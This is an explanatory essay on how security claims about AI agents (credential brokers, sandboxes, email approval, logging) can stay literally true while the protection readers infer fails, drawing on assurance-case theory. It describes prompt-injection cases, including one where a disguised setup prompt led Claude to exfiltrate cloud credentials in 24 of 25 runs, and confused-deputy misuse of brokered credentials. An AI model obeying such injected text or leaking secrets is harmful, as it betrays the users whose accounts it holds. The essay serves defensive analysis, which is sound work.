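# Security claims about AI agents that stay literally true while their justification fails

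## What a security claim about an AI agent says and what readers take from it

An AI agent is software in which a model, usually a large language model, carries out a task by calling other programs, reading the results and choosing the next call. Agents now read people's email, edit their files and act on their accounts, so the companies that supply and operate them publish security claims, which are statements about what the agents cannot do. For example, a supplier may write that the model never sees a password, or an operator may write that a person approves every email the agent sends.

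A security claim about an AI agent can stay true when the protection readers expect from it is absent, because the claim usually describes one control and the protection also depends on conditions the claim leaves out. Checking that control can show that a claim is false, but it may not reveal that one of the other conditions has failed.

### The parts of an agent

In a simple example from *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a text file. The agent searches the mailbox, opens messages and writes to the disk, one call after another.

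The model in this example only takes in and produces text, and some of its output is requests for actions. The harness is the software around the model that builds its context (the text it receives at each step), runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. Tools are the functions the harness lets the model call, such as email search or a web browser. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, programs and network connections the agent's code can reach. A credential is a secret, such as a password, key or token, that lets its holder act on a service. Outbound network access, or egress, is the agent's ability to send data to other machines.

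*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines a harness as including control mechanisms (limits, checks and fixed actions) as well as the loop, the tools and context management. A security claim about an agent is therefore a claim about a model in a particular harness. The harness also affects what an agent can do. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, cite a test of 50 mobile programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another.

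Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly follows as instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Agents are vulnerable because language models receive the user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text, with no reliable mark of which part has authority. An attacker needs access only to something the model will read, not to the model itself. If the attack succeeds, the agent becomes a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

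Researchers have trained models to resist such text, with partial success. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security outside it. Anthropic, itself a supplier, similarly says in *How we contain Claude across products* that training and filters affect what an agent tends to do, but only its environment can put a hard limit on what it can reach. A supplier can therefore use words like "never" and "only" about a firewall but cannot honestly use them about a model's good behaviour, which helps explain why so many security claims are about sandboxes, network rules and permissions.

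### The literal claim and the implied protection

Advertising regulators have long dealt with true statements that imply more than they state. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983), the American consumer-protection agency, distinguishes express claims, which a seller makes outright, from implied claims, which a reasonable reader infers from the whole ad. FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for small businesses that reprints the agency's advice, illustrates the difference with a mouthwash. "ABC Mouthwash prevents colds" is an express claim. "ABC Mouthwash kills the germs that cause colds" implies the same claim, because a customer could reasonably conclude from it that the mouthwash prevents colds. The advertiser needs proof of both express and implied claims.

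The FTC does not hold a seller responsible for everything that readers imagine. Its statement quotes an earlier decision that a baker is not at fault when some people believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The test is how a reasonable member of the intended audience would understand the claim, so the agency judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. If reasonable readers find two meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. This is enforcement policy on consumer advertising, decades older than AI agents, and it doesn't settle any question about an agent's documentation, but the distinction between reasonable and unreasonable readings still applies there.

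For a security claim it helps to write the pieces down separately. Let P be the literal claim, what the sentence strictly says. Let Q be the implied protection, what readers take the sentence to promise. Between them stand the assumptions, A1 to An, which are conditions outside the literal claim that must hold for P to deliver Q. The warrant is the reason for moving from one to the other:

**If P is true, and A1, A2, … An all hold, then Q.**

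Suppose a homeowner says, "I lock the front door every night" (P). A guest concludes that nobody can get in at night without a key (Q). Q follows from P only if at least three assumptions hold: the lock resists forcing, no stranger has a copy of the key, and every other way in, including the window beside the door, stays shut. The owner mentions none of these assumptions, and doing so would sound odd in ordinary conversation.

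For agents, the list of assumptions is longer and less familiar. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets out the general ones for any design that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. The guarantee depends on the policy (the rules that say what the agent may do), on the parts that enforce it working correctly, and on every relevant action passing through the check. Even perfect enforcement does not show that the policy captures what the user and the organisation wanted, and the paper treats checking this as an open research problem. In *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) takes a similar approach to record-keeping, mapping each kind of claim that an agent's records might support to the mechanism behind it, its assumptions, its limitations and the threats to it.

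Suppliers sometimes publish the warrant along with the claim. For example, Anthropic's article on containment says that "if credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't be exfiltrated" (smuggled out). Readers can at least examine that step, whereas many claims state only P and leave readers to infer the rest.

### Four cases

Once P, Q and the assumptions are apart, a claim can stand in four relations to the protection.

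1. **P is false.** The owner forgot to lock the door.
2. **P is true and Q holds.** The owner locked the door, the window is shut, and the other assumptions hold too.
3. **P is true but Q never followed.** The owner locked the door, but the window has had no latch since the house was built.
4. **P is true, and Q followed until an assumption changed.** The owner still locks the door every night, but in July somebody opened the window for air and left it open.

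A neighbour who tries the door handle at midnight will notice if someone forgot to lock it. But if a window has no latch or stands open, the neighbour will still report that all is well, because the door is locked. Checking only the control named in the claim, however often and honestly, reveals neither problem. In both cases the claim is true but the house is not secure, and the two cases call for different precautions. A careful visitor could have found the missing latch on the first day by asking how else someone might get in, but no inspection that day could have found a window that somebody opened later, in July.

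Gertler and colleagues distinguish an agent's sandbox, which sets the boundary its code cannot cross, from its permissions, which determine what it may do inside that boundary without asking. A properly isolated agent can still carry out an unauthorised, destructive operation on the files in its own workspace. The claim "The agent cannot leave its sandbox" remains true in that case, but it never implied that the user's work was safe from the agent, since the work was inside the sandbox too. Gertler and colleagues add that readers of a document reporting a single "security layer" cannot tell whether the system is exposed to a breach of the boundary or to misuse within it.

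A customer might say, "We reviewed every connector before we enabled it." A connector links the agent to an outside service. Anthropic warns that a tool hosted on someone else's server can change its behaviour at any time after a customer approves it, so the decision made at installation may no longer apply. The customer's statement would still be true after such a change, because it describes only the past review.

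Some assumptions concern the model itself. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering article about a hosted agent service, gives an example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early when it was running out of context, so engineers added periodic resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the resets had no purpose when it ran in the same harness. Only efficiency was at stake, but a security control designed around what a model cannot do becomes outdated in the same way. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, lists events that can invalidate a claim that was well supported the day before, including dependency updates, changes of model, prompt, configuration or policy, shifts in the environment, and the discovery of a new attack.

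It is not always clear whether a security claim never implied protection or whether the protection it implied has lapsed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent whose owner grants it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The claim "We evaluated the agent's permissions" would remain true throughout. But some of the protection was never there, because the access was too broad from the first day, and some was lost later as other agents came to trust the agent.

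An outsider may be unable to tell which of the four cases applies. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) therefore allows three verdicts on a claim: supported, contradicted, and undecidable when the necessary records are missing. This uncertainty is about P, and an auditor who establishes P beyond doubt still has to examine every assumption. In the literature on assurance cases (structured arguments that a system has some property), a reason to doubt such an argument is called a "defeater".

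### Five common claims

The claims below correspond to controls that suppliers and operators of agents commonly offer.

| Control | Literal claim (P) | Implied protection (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | No credential enters the model's context. | An attacker who influences the agent cannot misuse the account. |
| Network | The agent can connect only to approved domains. | Private data cannot reach an attacker. |
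| Human approval | A person approves every external email. | No harmful or unintended email goes out. |
| Read-only access | The agent can read the database but cannot write to it. | The agent cannot do harm with its access. |
| Logging | The system logs every action. | Investigators can reconstruct what the agent did and on whose authority. |

The right-hand column is an interpretation of how a reasonable buyer might read each sentence. It is not based on a survey of buyers.

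Security claims about an agent's credentials differ in which part of the system they cover. In *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic writes that access tokens are never reachable from the sandbox where the agent's code runs, and that the harness "is never made aware of any credentials". Anthropic's product announcement *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a partner's firewall that adds credentials at the edge of the network "so they never enter the sandbox". *ClawLess* (2026), a research design for confining agents, has the rule that no important credential should enter the agent's context. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox, the harness and the context are three different literal claims, although a hurried reader may take them as the same promise. *ClawLess* also explains that the rule needs a supporting mechanism because the agent still has to use outside services that require credentials.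 Its design lets the agent refer to a credential without reading it. Commercial systems often use a credential broker, a component outside the agent's reach that attaches the secret to each request.

Zhao describes six claims as common for operators, including claims about approval and logging. In its account of its own products, Anthropic describes approved domains as a network control and read-only database access as a way to limit the damage an agent can do.

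### Who relies on the claims

According to Zhao, claims of this kind appear in system documentation, answers to procurement questions and incident reports, where other people may later need to check them. Different readers need different information from the same claim. In Dykstra's account, an auditor asks which evidence supports the claim, what scope and assumptions limit it, and who accepted the remaining uncertainty. An executive or purchaser needs to know which unknowns the organisation is taking on and which risks it cannot pass to the vendor.

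Buyers often have little besides the supplier's word. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries, and only four of the agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than of the model inside it. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index is based on public documents and correspondence with developers, not experimental tests of the agents, so its readers still rely largely on what suppliers chose to disclose.

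Customers' own security teams are better placed to question such claims. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that originally ran wholly inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer sealed off from the real one), their security staff asked why their monitoring software could not see inside. According to Anthropic, the isolation that contained the agent also shut out the monitoring software. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. A team that took "isolated" to mean "under our control" would have been right that the agent was contained but wrong to assume they could watch what it did as it happened.

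Users also rely on security claims less visibly, by giving up other precautions. Anthropic notes that a tight boundary around an agent lets people relax their oversight and run it unattended, and that an agent with read-only access to a database suits far more settings than one that can write to a live system. Relaxing oversight and using the agent in more settings are sensible decisions if the protection is real. If it isn't, the user has neither the protection nor the supervision it was supposed to replace.

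AI agents can also be readers of security claims. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) tested ten models in a setting where an agent must decide how much confidential intellectual property to disclose, and where special hardware may or may not protect the exchange. A written assurance of confidentiality raised disclosure even without proof. Evidence that the hardware had passed a check led some models to disclose much more and a few to disclose less, while others did not change. A failed check reduced disclosure in all ten models to below the level with no protected hardware. The study shows that an unsupported claim can change how much a language model discloses, but it does not measure how human buyers behave.

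## How a justification can fail while the claim stays true

The step from "a person approves every external email" to "no harmful email goes out" is an inference. Since the 1950s, philosophers of argument have studied how such inferences fail. Safety engineers later adopted their vocabulary to look for weak points in arguments about aircraft, reactors and medical devices, and that vocabulary also applies to security claims about AI agents with little change.

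### Warrants and defeaters

In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the word "warrant" for the rule that connects a fact to a conclusion. In his best-known example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so presumably Harry is a British subject. The warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. But Harry's parents may both have been foreigners, or he may since have become an American. In either case, the conclusion no longer follows from his birth in Bermuda, even though he was still born there.

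John Pollock, who studied defeasible reasoning (reasoning that new information can overturn), distinguished two kinds of defeater. Suppose an observer concludes that an object is red because it looks red. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. For example, a reliable witness who saw the object in daylight might report that it is white. An undercutting defeater breaks the connection between the reason and the conclusion. The observer might learn that the object is lit by red lamps, which can make white things look red. The observer then loses the original reason for believing the object is red but gains no evidence that it isn't, because red things also look red under red lamps.

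Undercutting defeaters are easy to overlook in security. If somebody leaves a window open, a search for burglaries will find none until a burglar comes in.

An argument can also fail because a premise is false. Prakken's *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments* describes attacks on an argument's conclusion (rebutting), inference (undercutting) and premises (undermining). *Eliminative Induction*, a 2013 paper by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, illustrates all three with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. If Tweety is a penguin, the conclusion is false. If Tweety is a bat, the premise is false. If Tweety is a juvenile of a species that flies, the premise is true but the conclusion is uncertain, because the inference doesn't hold for young birds.

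### Eliminating doubts one at a time

Goodenough and colleagues built on this classification to develop a method that engineers now call eliminative argumentation. It uses Francis Bacon's idea that confidence in a claim should grow only as people find and remove reasons to doubt it. On this view, a successful test supports a claim only by removing doubts about it.

Their worked example is the claim that the keypad markings on a medical device are unambiguous. The evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors. They raise two doubts about the review: an undermining defeater (the reviewed design may not be the current one) and an undercutting defeater (the review process may have been deficient). They also raise four doubts about the logs: the logs may be inaccurate, there may have been too few trials to reveal every confusing situation, the users may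 have been unusual, or they may have worked in unusual conditions.

In the example, the team removes four of these six doubts, leaving open those about unusual users and unusual conditions. It writes its confidence as 4|6, which means "four out of six" and is neither a fraction nor the probability that the claim is true.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) criticizes the count because the method doesn't define how much confidence should rise when a doubt is removed. Security claims face a further problem, since the count includes only the doubts that somebody thought of. A team that lists two doubts and removes both scores 2|2, the top mark, while a more careful team that lists six and removes four scores 4|6. Goodenough and colleagues answer that the total matters little and that readers should look at the doubts still open, though they accept that people can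 always find more. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that engineers have nonetheless used the method on real systems, including the one that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

### What an assurance case contains

An assurance case sets out in full the kind of argument that a security claim leaves unspoken. An invented case for the email claim would have these parts:

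1. The claim states the property that matters. Here it is that no harmful or unintended email leaves the company.
2. The context fixes where the claim applies, for instance to one agent, one mailbox and one group of approvers.
3. The argument gives the reasons for the claim. In this case it has a single step: a person approves every external email, so no harmful one goes out.
4. The evidence consists of observations of the system. Testers had the agent try to send fifty emails, and all fifty waited for approval.

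Real cases have many such steps, arranged in a tree with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that evidence shows "something measured", whereas the argument needs "something useful", and that the difference can hide a mistake. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked statisticians in New York where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage, 1.55 in the fuel system and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But planes with heavy engine damage had not come back to be counted, so Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines. The counts were correct, so a more careful recount would not have revealed the mistake.

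### How Assurance 2.0 treats assumptions and doubts

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter way of building assurance cases, first set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Its reasoning steps generally carry a side-claim, which states what must be true for the step to work:

**If the side-claim and all the sub-claims are true, then the parent claim is true.**

This has the same form as the rule that P and the assumptions together give Q. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a side-claim is logically the same as any other sub-claim, but they keep it separate so that reviewers give it proper attention. For the email claim, the side-claim might be that approvers see each whole message and can judge it.

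Bloomfield and Rushby also ask that every step be deductive. They argue that if the sub-claims only "strongly suggest" the parent claim, either the step is faulty or a sub-claim is missing. The finished case should be "indefeasible", meaning its authors are confident that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that this is very demanding.

Developers and reviewers attach defeaters to any part of the tree they doubt, and each defeater must end in one of three ways:

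- Someone refutes it by showing that the doubt is mistaken.
- Someone confirms it, and the developers repair the argument or the system.
- The developers accept it as a residual doubt, after judging that its likelihood and worst consequences are small enough.

Small residual doubts can add up, so developers also have to watch how many there are. Bloomfield and Rushby say that ten minor doubts might be acceptable where a hundred would not.

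Until the developers settle a defeater, the claim it affects counts as "unsupported", and so does every claim above it, up to the top of the tree. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains why these claims don't count as false. A step in the argument shows only that the parent claim is true if the claims below it are true, so it would be a fallacy to conclude that the parent is false because one of them is false. If approvers can't see the messages they approve, that doesn't mean a harmful email has gone out.

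Their example is a new electric light. An electrician argues that the light is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK. A reviewer objects that the parts may work now and fail soon. Nothing is broken, but the claim that the light is OK loses its support, and the remedy is to add how long the light should last. "The agent can connect only to approved domains" also lacks a time period.

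Assurance 2.0 is less suited to detecting when an assumption stops holding after a system goes into use. Its rules count a recorded assumption as true unless someone attaches a defeater to it. They also check only that the evidence is present, and leave its merit to human reviewers. Bloomfield and colleagues describe defeaters as a "transient phenomenon", active while people develop or assess a case. Bloomfield and Rushby do expect developers to explain why their assumptions will continue to hold, but a completed tree for an AI agent could still pass its automatic checks after an update had made one of those assumptions false.

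### Stale evidence and a broken step

In the invented email case, two quite different changes could weaken the argument while P stays true:

```
Q: No harmful or unintended email goes out.
|
|-- Side-claim: approvers see each whole message and can judge it.
|      BROKEN STEP: the screen now shows only the subject line.
|
`-- P: A person approves every external email.
    |
    `-- Evidence: fifty test emails all waited for approval.
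           STALE EVIDENCE: the test used last year's version.
```

Suppose the supplier replaces the software that sends the agent's mail, and nobody repeats the test. The new software happens to wait for approval too, so P is still true. But the company no longer has good grounds for saying so, because its evidence is about software it has stopped using. Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* describes a believer in the same position, whose critical belief is true by accident and poorly justified. The defeater here is an undermining one below P in the tree, and repeating the test removes it.

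Suppose instead that the supplier keeps the old software but redesigns the approval screen to show only the recipient and the subject line. A person still approves every email, and when testers repeat the test, all fifty messages still wait for approval. P is true and the evidence for it is recent, but approvers can no longer see what they are approving, so P is no longer a reason to believe Q. This is an undercutting defeater. It applies to the side-claim, which sits beside P in the tree, so no test of P will detect it.

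In one of Assurance 2.0's two methods for estimating confidence, the confidence in a parent claim is the confidence in the side-claim multiplied by the confidence in each sub-claim. Suppose that before the redesign, the company is 90% confident in P and 95% confident in the side-claim, which gives about 86% for Q. Afterwards, new tests raise its confidence in P to 99%, but its confidence in the side-claim falls to 20%, so its confidence in Q drops to about 20%. Even complete certainty about P would not raise Q above 20%. Meanwhile, the company's file of successful tests keeps growing, and a reader who sees only that file may come to trust the system more.

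### Seven days to take a model offline

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Developers can't test in advance whether a model would help with kinds of attack nobody has seen yet, so the argument relies on noticing such an attack and switching the model off before the attack causes much harm. One branch of the argument is the claim that such an attack will do no more than $1 billion of damage in seven days. Another is the claim that the company needs at most seven days to detect the attack and take the model offline. The paper describes these details as hypothetical.

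The seven-day claim rests on three sub-claims:

- Monitoring detects every novel attack within 1 day.
- The company updates its safety case within 5 days of detecting the attack.
- The company takes the model offline within 1 day of the top-level safety claim becoming false.

One, five and one days add up to seven only if there are no gaps between the activities. Barrett and colleagues therefore add a side-claim that the company carries out the activities "sequentially and without delay between them", and note that an evaluator might well doubt it. The invented day counts below show what happens if the side-claim is false.

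| Event | Without a gap | With an invented gap |
|---|---|---|
| The attack begins | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Monitoring detects it | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| The updated safety case is ready | Day 6 | Day 6 |
| A committee declares the top-level claim false | Day 6 | Day 9 |
| The model goes offline | Day 7 | Day 10 |

In the right-hand column, monitoring took one day, the update came five days after detection, and the shutdown came one day after the committee's decision. Each of the three teams could truthfully report that it had met its deadline, but the model stayed online for ten days.

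The gap has to fall between the two deadlines, after the update is ready and before the last day begins, as the committee's three days of deliberation do. If the company had instead been slow to start updating the safety case, it would have broken the second sub-claim, because those five days run from detection. The example also depends on treating the top-level claim as "becoming false" when the committee says so. A stricter reader could say that it became false on day 6, when the updated case showed the problem, and that the shutdown was late. The wording allows both readings, and a company under pressure has a reason to prefer the more lenient one.

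Barrett and colleagues raise another doubt about the same argument. The evidence for a shutdown within one day is a successful test of the emergency procedure, but the company might not follow that procedure under real pressure, when a shutdown would cost it money. If so, the third sub-claim may be false. The committee's delay is harder to spot because it leaves all three sub-claims true.

Barrett and colleagues also gave the three sub-claims illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 on their evidence, which multiply to about 0.43. Including the four side-claims lowered confidence in the seven-day claim to 0.2, so the side-claims reduced confidence by about the same factor as the sub-claims did. For confidence in the claim to reach 95%, each of the seven components would need a probability of about 99.3%. These results assume that the components are independent, although the same budget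 and staff might affect several of them. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the absolute values mean little and are useful only for comparing arguments.

Such a calculation can make a case look stronger when a developer leaves out an assumption, because adding any uncertain claim lowers the total. Bloomfield and Rushby guard against this by requiring reviewers to judge whether the argument is sound before anyone calculates a probability. If a developer removes a side-claim that a step needs, the conclusion no longer follows and the case should fail, but this safeguard works only if a reviewer notices the omission.

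### A taxonomy of real-world defeaters

A list of common defeaters, or doubts about an argument, may help reviewers notice them. For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues searched the literature from 2004 to 2024 for published safety arguments that included defeaters. Many papers contained part of an assurance case but no defeaters. After following citations and adding arguments from their own work on small drones, they had six safety arguments from ten papers. Two of the researchers independently labelled each distinct defeater, then compared their labels and merged them into seven categories.

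| Category | What is in doubt | Example for a small drone |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The reasoning | "The drone is safe because it has a collision avoidance system." |
| Contextual | Whether operating conditions match the assumptions | Strong wind drains the battery faster than expected. |
| Evidence validity | The data or tests | Tests of the maximum wind speed left out turbulent wind. |
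| Requirements | Whether the requirements are complete, correct and current | The interference detector misses new forms of wireless communication. |
| Structural | The design | A short circuit damages the only transmitter. |
| Adversarial | Whether someone will attack the system | An attacker jams the radio link. |
| Uncertainty | What people know or can predict | Random turbulence causes the drone to hit an obstacle. |

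Several of the examples also apply to AI agents. The error in the collision avoidance argument is to treat a necessary condition for safety as a sufficient one. A buyer who thinks an agent is safe because a person approves its emails makes the same error. One of the logical fallacies is to assume that what is true of the parts is true of the whole. Someone who adds up three deadlines and forgets the time between them makes this mistake.

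The categories sort doubts by source, so they don't by themselves separate stale evidence from a broken step. A contextual defeater, for example, can affect either the evidence or the claims. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap, that their sample is small and that published cases may reinforce known patterns and miss new ones. They applied the taxonomy to one further case, a system that authorises drone flights, and left user studies for later. "Real-world" here means that analysts wrote down these doubts about real systems, not that the doubts record what went wrong. The group's later paper, *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), proposes a standard form for documenting each doubt.

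For agent security, the adversarial category is the least detailed. It has one subtype, malicious intent, and Gohar and colleagues refer readers to specialised lists of attacks for more detail. An attacker who wants to misuse an agent's account will look for a condition that the agent's security case omits, whereas wind would expose such a gap in a drone's safety case only by chance.

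## The claim that the model never sees a credential

Suppliers word this claim in several ways. In the April 2026 article on Managed Agents quoted earlier, Anthropic said the sandbox could not reach access tokens. In May, Anthropic wrote that keeping credentials out of the sandbox prevents their theft, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a model looking for an unexpected way to finish its task. Anthropic also told customers that "the agent never sees your key" when it announced another Managed Agents feature.

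The claim that the model never sees a credential means only that no credential enters the model's context (P). VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials* describes deployments in which credentials do pass through the agent, so that a compromised agent "has everything it needs to cause damage". A reader may infer that an agent without credentials can't cause damage, and therefore that an attacker who influences it can't misuse the account (Q).

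### One request through a credential broker

Suppose Alice asks an agent to summarise her sales team's Slack channel. The agent reaches Slack through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. In the design that Anthropic describes in its April article and in Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, the request takes this path:

1. An operator stores Alice's Slack token in a vault outside the sandbox and starts a session that names her vault.
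2. The model asks for a tool call, such as reading the last fifty messages in the sales channel. The request contains no Slack token.
3. A proxy, which is a program that forwards requests, receives the call together with a token that identifies the session.
4. The proxy uses the session token to find the vault and fetches the credential that matches the Slack server's address.
5. The proxy attaches the credential and sends the request to Slack.
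6. Slack checks the credential and returns the messages, which the model then reads.

Slack receives a valid credential whether the request resulted from Alice's question, a mistake by the model or a stranger's message, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

Many command-line programs need a different arrangement because they look for a key in an environment variable, a named setting that any program in the sandbox can read. Anthropic's vault puts a placeholder there and swaps in the real key as the request leaves the sandbox. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar swap for agents on a developer's own computer. In *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token*, Schmid (2026) explains how to do it with Google's Gemini API, where the sandbox's GitHub token is the word "dummy".

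The swap works only for programs that send the key unchanged. Some services, including Amazon's cloud, require the program to sign each request with the key, and Anthropic warns that a signature computed from a placeholder is invalid. An operator who needs such a service must find another way to log in, and the easiest may be to put a real key in the sandbox.

### Three promises in similar words

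"Not seen by the model" means the text of the secret never enters the context. The secret may still be in a file or an environment variable in the sandbox. LangChain, which develops software for building agents, makes roughly this promise when it says that its runtime supplies a GitHub token as an environment variable "without storing it in thread state" (the saved record of the conversation). Unless another control prevents it, a manipulated agent could print that variable, which would put the token in the context.

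"Not handled by the agent" means that the agent can do its work without passing the secret around. Anthropic wires a repository's token into the sandbox's Git settings, so that pushing code works "without the agent ever handling the token itself". Anthropic's article presents this as a way to keep tokens unreachable, though the quoted words could also describe a token in a settings file that the agent could access but doesn't need to. A developer reference called *Managed Agents* supports the stronger reading. It says that a proxy outside the sandbox adds the token and that code inside "cannot read or exfiltrate it". The reference appears to be Anthropic's, but the text comes from a copy in a third-party package. Anthropic's current public page, *Accessing GitHub*, says only that the token is not returned in API responses.

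"Not reachable from the sandbox" is the strongest of the three promises because it covers any code that runs there, regardless of the model's instructions. But it doesn't cover a token that a user pastes into the conversation.

The table compares current wording, including wording from Anthropic's *How agent identity works*. That document covers Claude Tag, an agent that people call on in Slack channels.

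| Product | Supplier's wording | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables in vaults (Anthropic) | "The agent never sees the secret value" | The sandbox holds a placeholder, so the stored key is out of reach. |
| Claude Tag (Anthropic) | The model and the sandbox "are not given the key" | The key is in neither place. |
| GitHub repositories (Anthropic) | "not echoed in API responses" | Anthropic's own interface won't return the token. |
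| Local sandboxes (Docker) | "the real value never enters the sandbox" | The key is out of reach, for credentials the proxy manages. |
| Gemini API agents (Schmid) | "the real token never enters the sandbox" | The token is out of reach. |
| Managed agents (LangChain) | "without storing it in thread state" | The saved conversation doesn't contain the token. |

Moving the sandbox can change who is responsible for keeping credentials from the model. Customers can run Managed Agents in their own sandboxes, but Anthropic tells them to run their own proxy if they want placeholders swapped for real credentials there. Some hosting companies supply an equivalent, such as the Vercel firewall that Anthropic recommends. A company that moves its agent without updating its security documentation may be describing a control it no longer has.

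### What the broker prevents

A credential broker solves a real problem. In the first version of Managed Agents, code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials. According to Anthropic, an attacker only had to convince Claude to read its own environment to steal tokens, and could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions.

In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step told Claude to read the file holding the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. If a broker had held the credentials instead, the file would have contained no usable credentials.

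Theft is worse than a single misuse because most tokens work for whoever presents them. A thief can use a stolen token from another machine, outside the agent's logs and limits, until it expires or somebody revokes it. Keys also spread without an attacker. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces how a key pasted into a chat ends up in the conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. If the key never enters the agent's context or its running code, most of these places never receive a copy.

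*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes the scattered keys that a broker is meant to replace. An audit at a healthcare technology company with nine agents found twelve keys in one agent's shell settings. It also found that other users could read configuration files on two machines. Maiti's design gives each agent a sidecar, a helper container that holds the keys. The sidecar adds the key to the agent's requests and forwards them, subject to limits on rate, destination and size. The paper reports on 90 days of work to secure the agents, but during that time they ran on virtual machines that still kept keys in files. The sidecar was part of the system the company was moving to, so the 90-day record is not evidence of how well it works.

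Two studies tested whether brokers keep secrets hidden. Kenney and colleagues tested the vault of their employer, Corvic AI. In September 2026 they ran fixed checks from inside its sandbox, once with a connection to GitHub and once with a connection to an economic data service. They looked for keys in the environment variables, in twelve places where programs usually keep credentials, and in the request as the program had prepared it. They sent requests to three "echo" sites, which return whatever they receive, to see whether the vault would attach a key for the wrong destination. They also tried to obtain an identity from the cloud machine. All 16 scored probes gave the expected result.

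In the second study, *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) built a broker of the same name and compared it with two systems that gave the agent its secrets directly. When prompts asked the agent to reveal an API key, both of those systems leaked it in every trial over HTTP, the ordinary web protocol, and CapSeal never did. No system leaked a key in the trials with SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers, so those trials don't show any benefit from the broker. CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical HTTP request, so speed is a weak argument against brokers.

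A buyer can learn little about misuse from the 16 probes. One of them required a login to succeed. In that probe, code that held no key requested the current user's details from GitHub, and GitHub returned an authenticated account. This result shows that the vault works, but also that whoever controls the code in the sandbox can act as that account, at least to read its profile. Kenney and colleagues didn't attack an agent with injected instructions or test what else the connection would permit. They also left out redirects, the capture of refreshed tokens and a compromised destination, and they call the vault "necessary rather than sufficient".

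Their own ratings of eight threats show the same imbalance. They scored each threat by multiplying likelihood by impact, with a maximum of 25. They estimated that the vault lowers the score for a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but lowers prompt injection only from 25 to 12 and a connection with too many privileges only from 20 to 15. Even though they sell the product, they give it little credit for limiting what an agent may do.

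### The confused deputy

An attacker who controls an agent's requests doesn't need the credential, because the proxy will attach the credential to any request it permits. Maiti acknowledges that whoever compromises the agent can use the sidecar proxy, though they don't get the keys.

The problem is older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL.

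One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records. The customer never obtained that licence, so the claim that "customers never hold the compiler's licence" would have remained true despite the loss.

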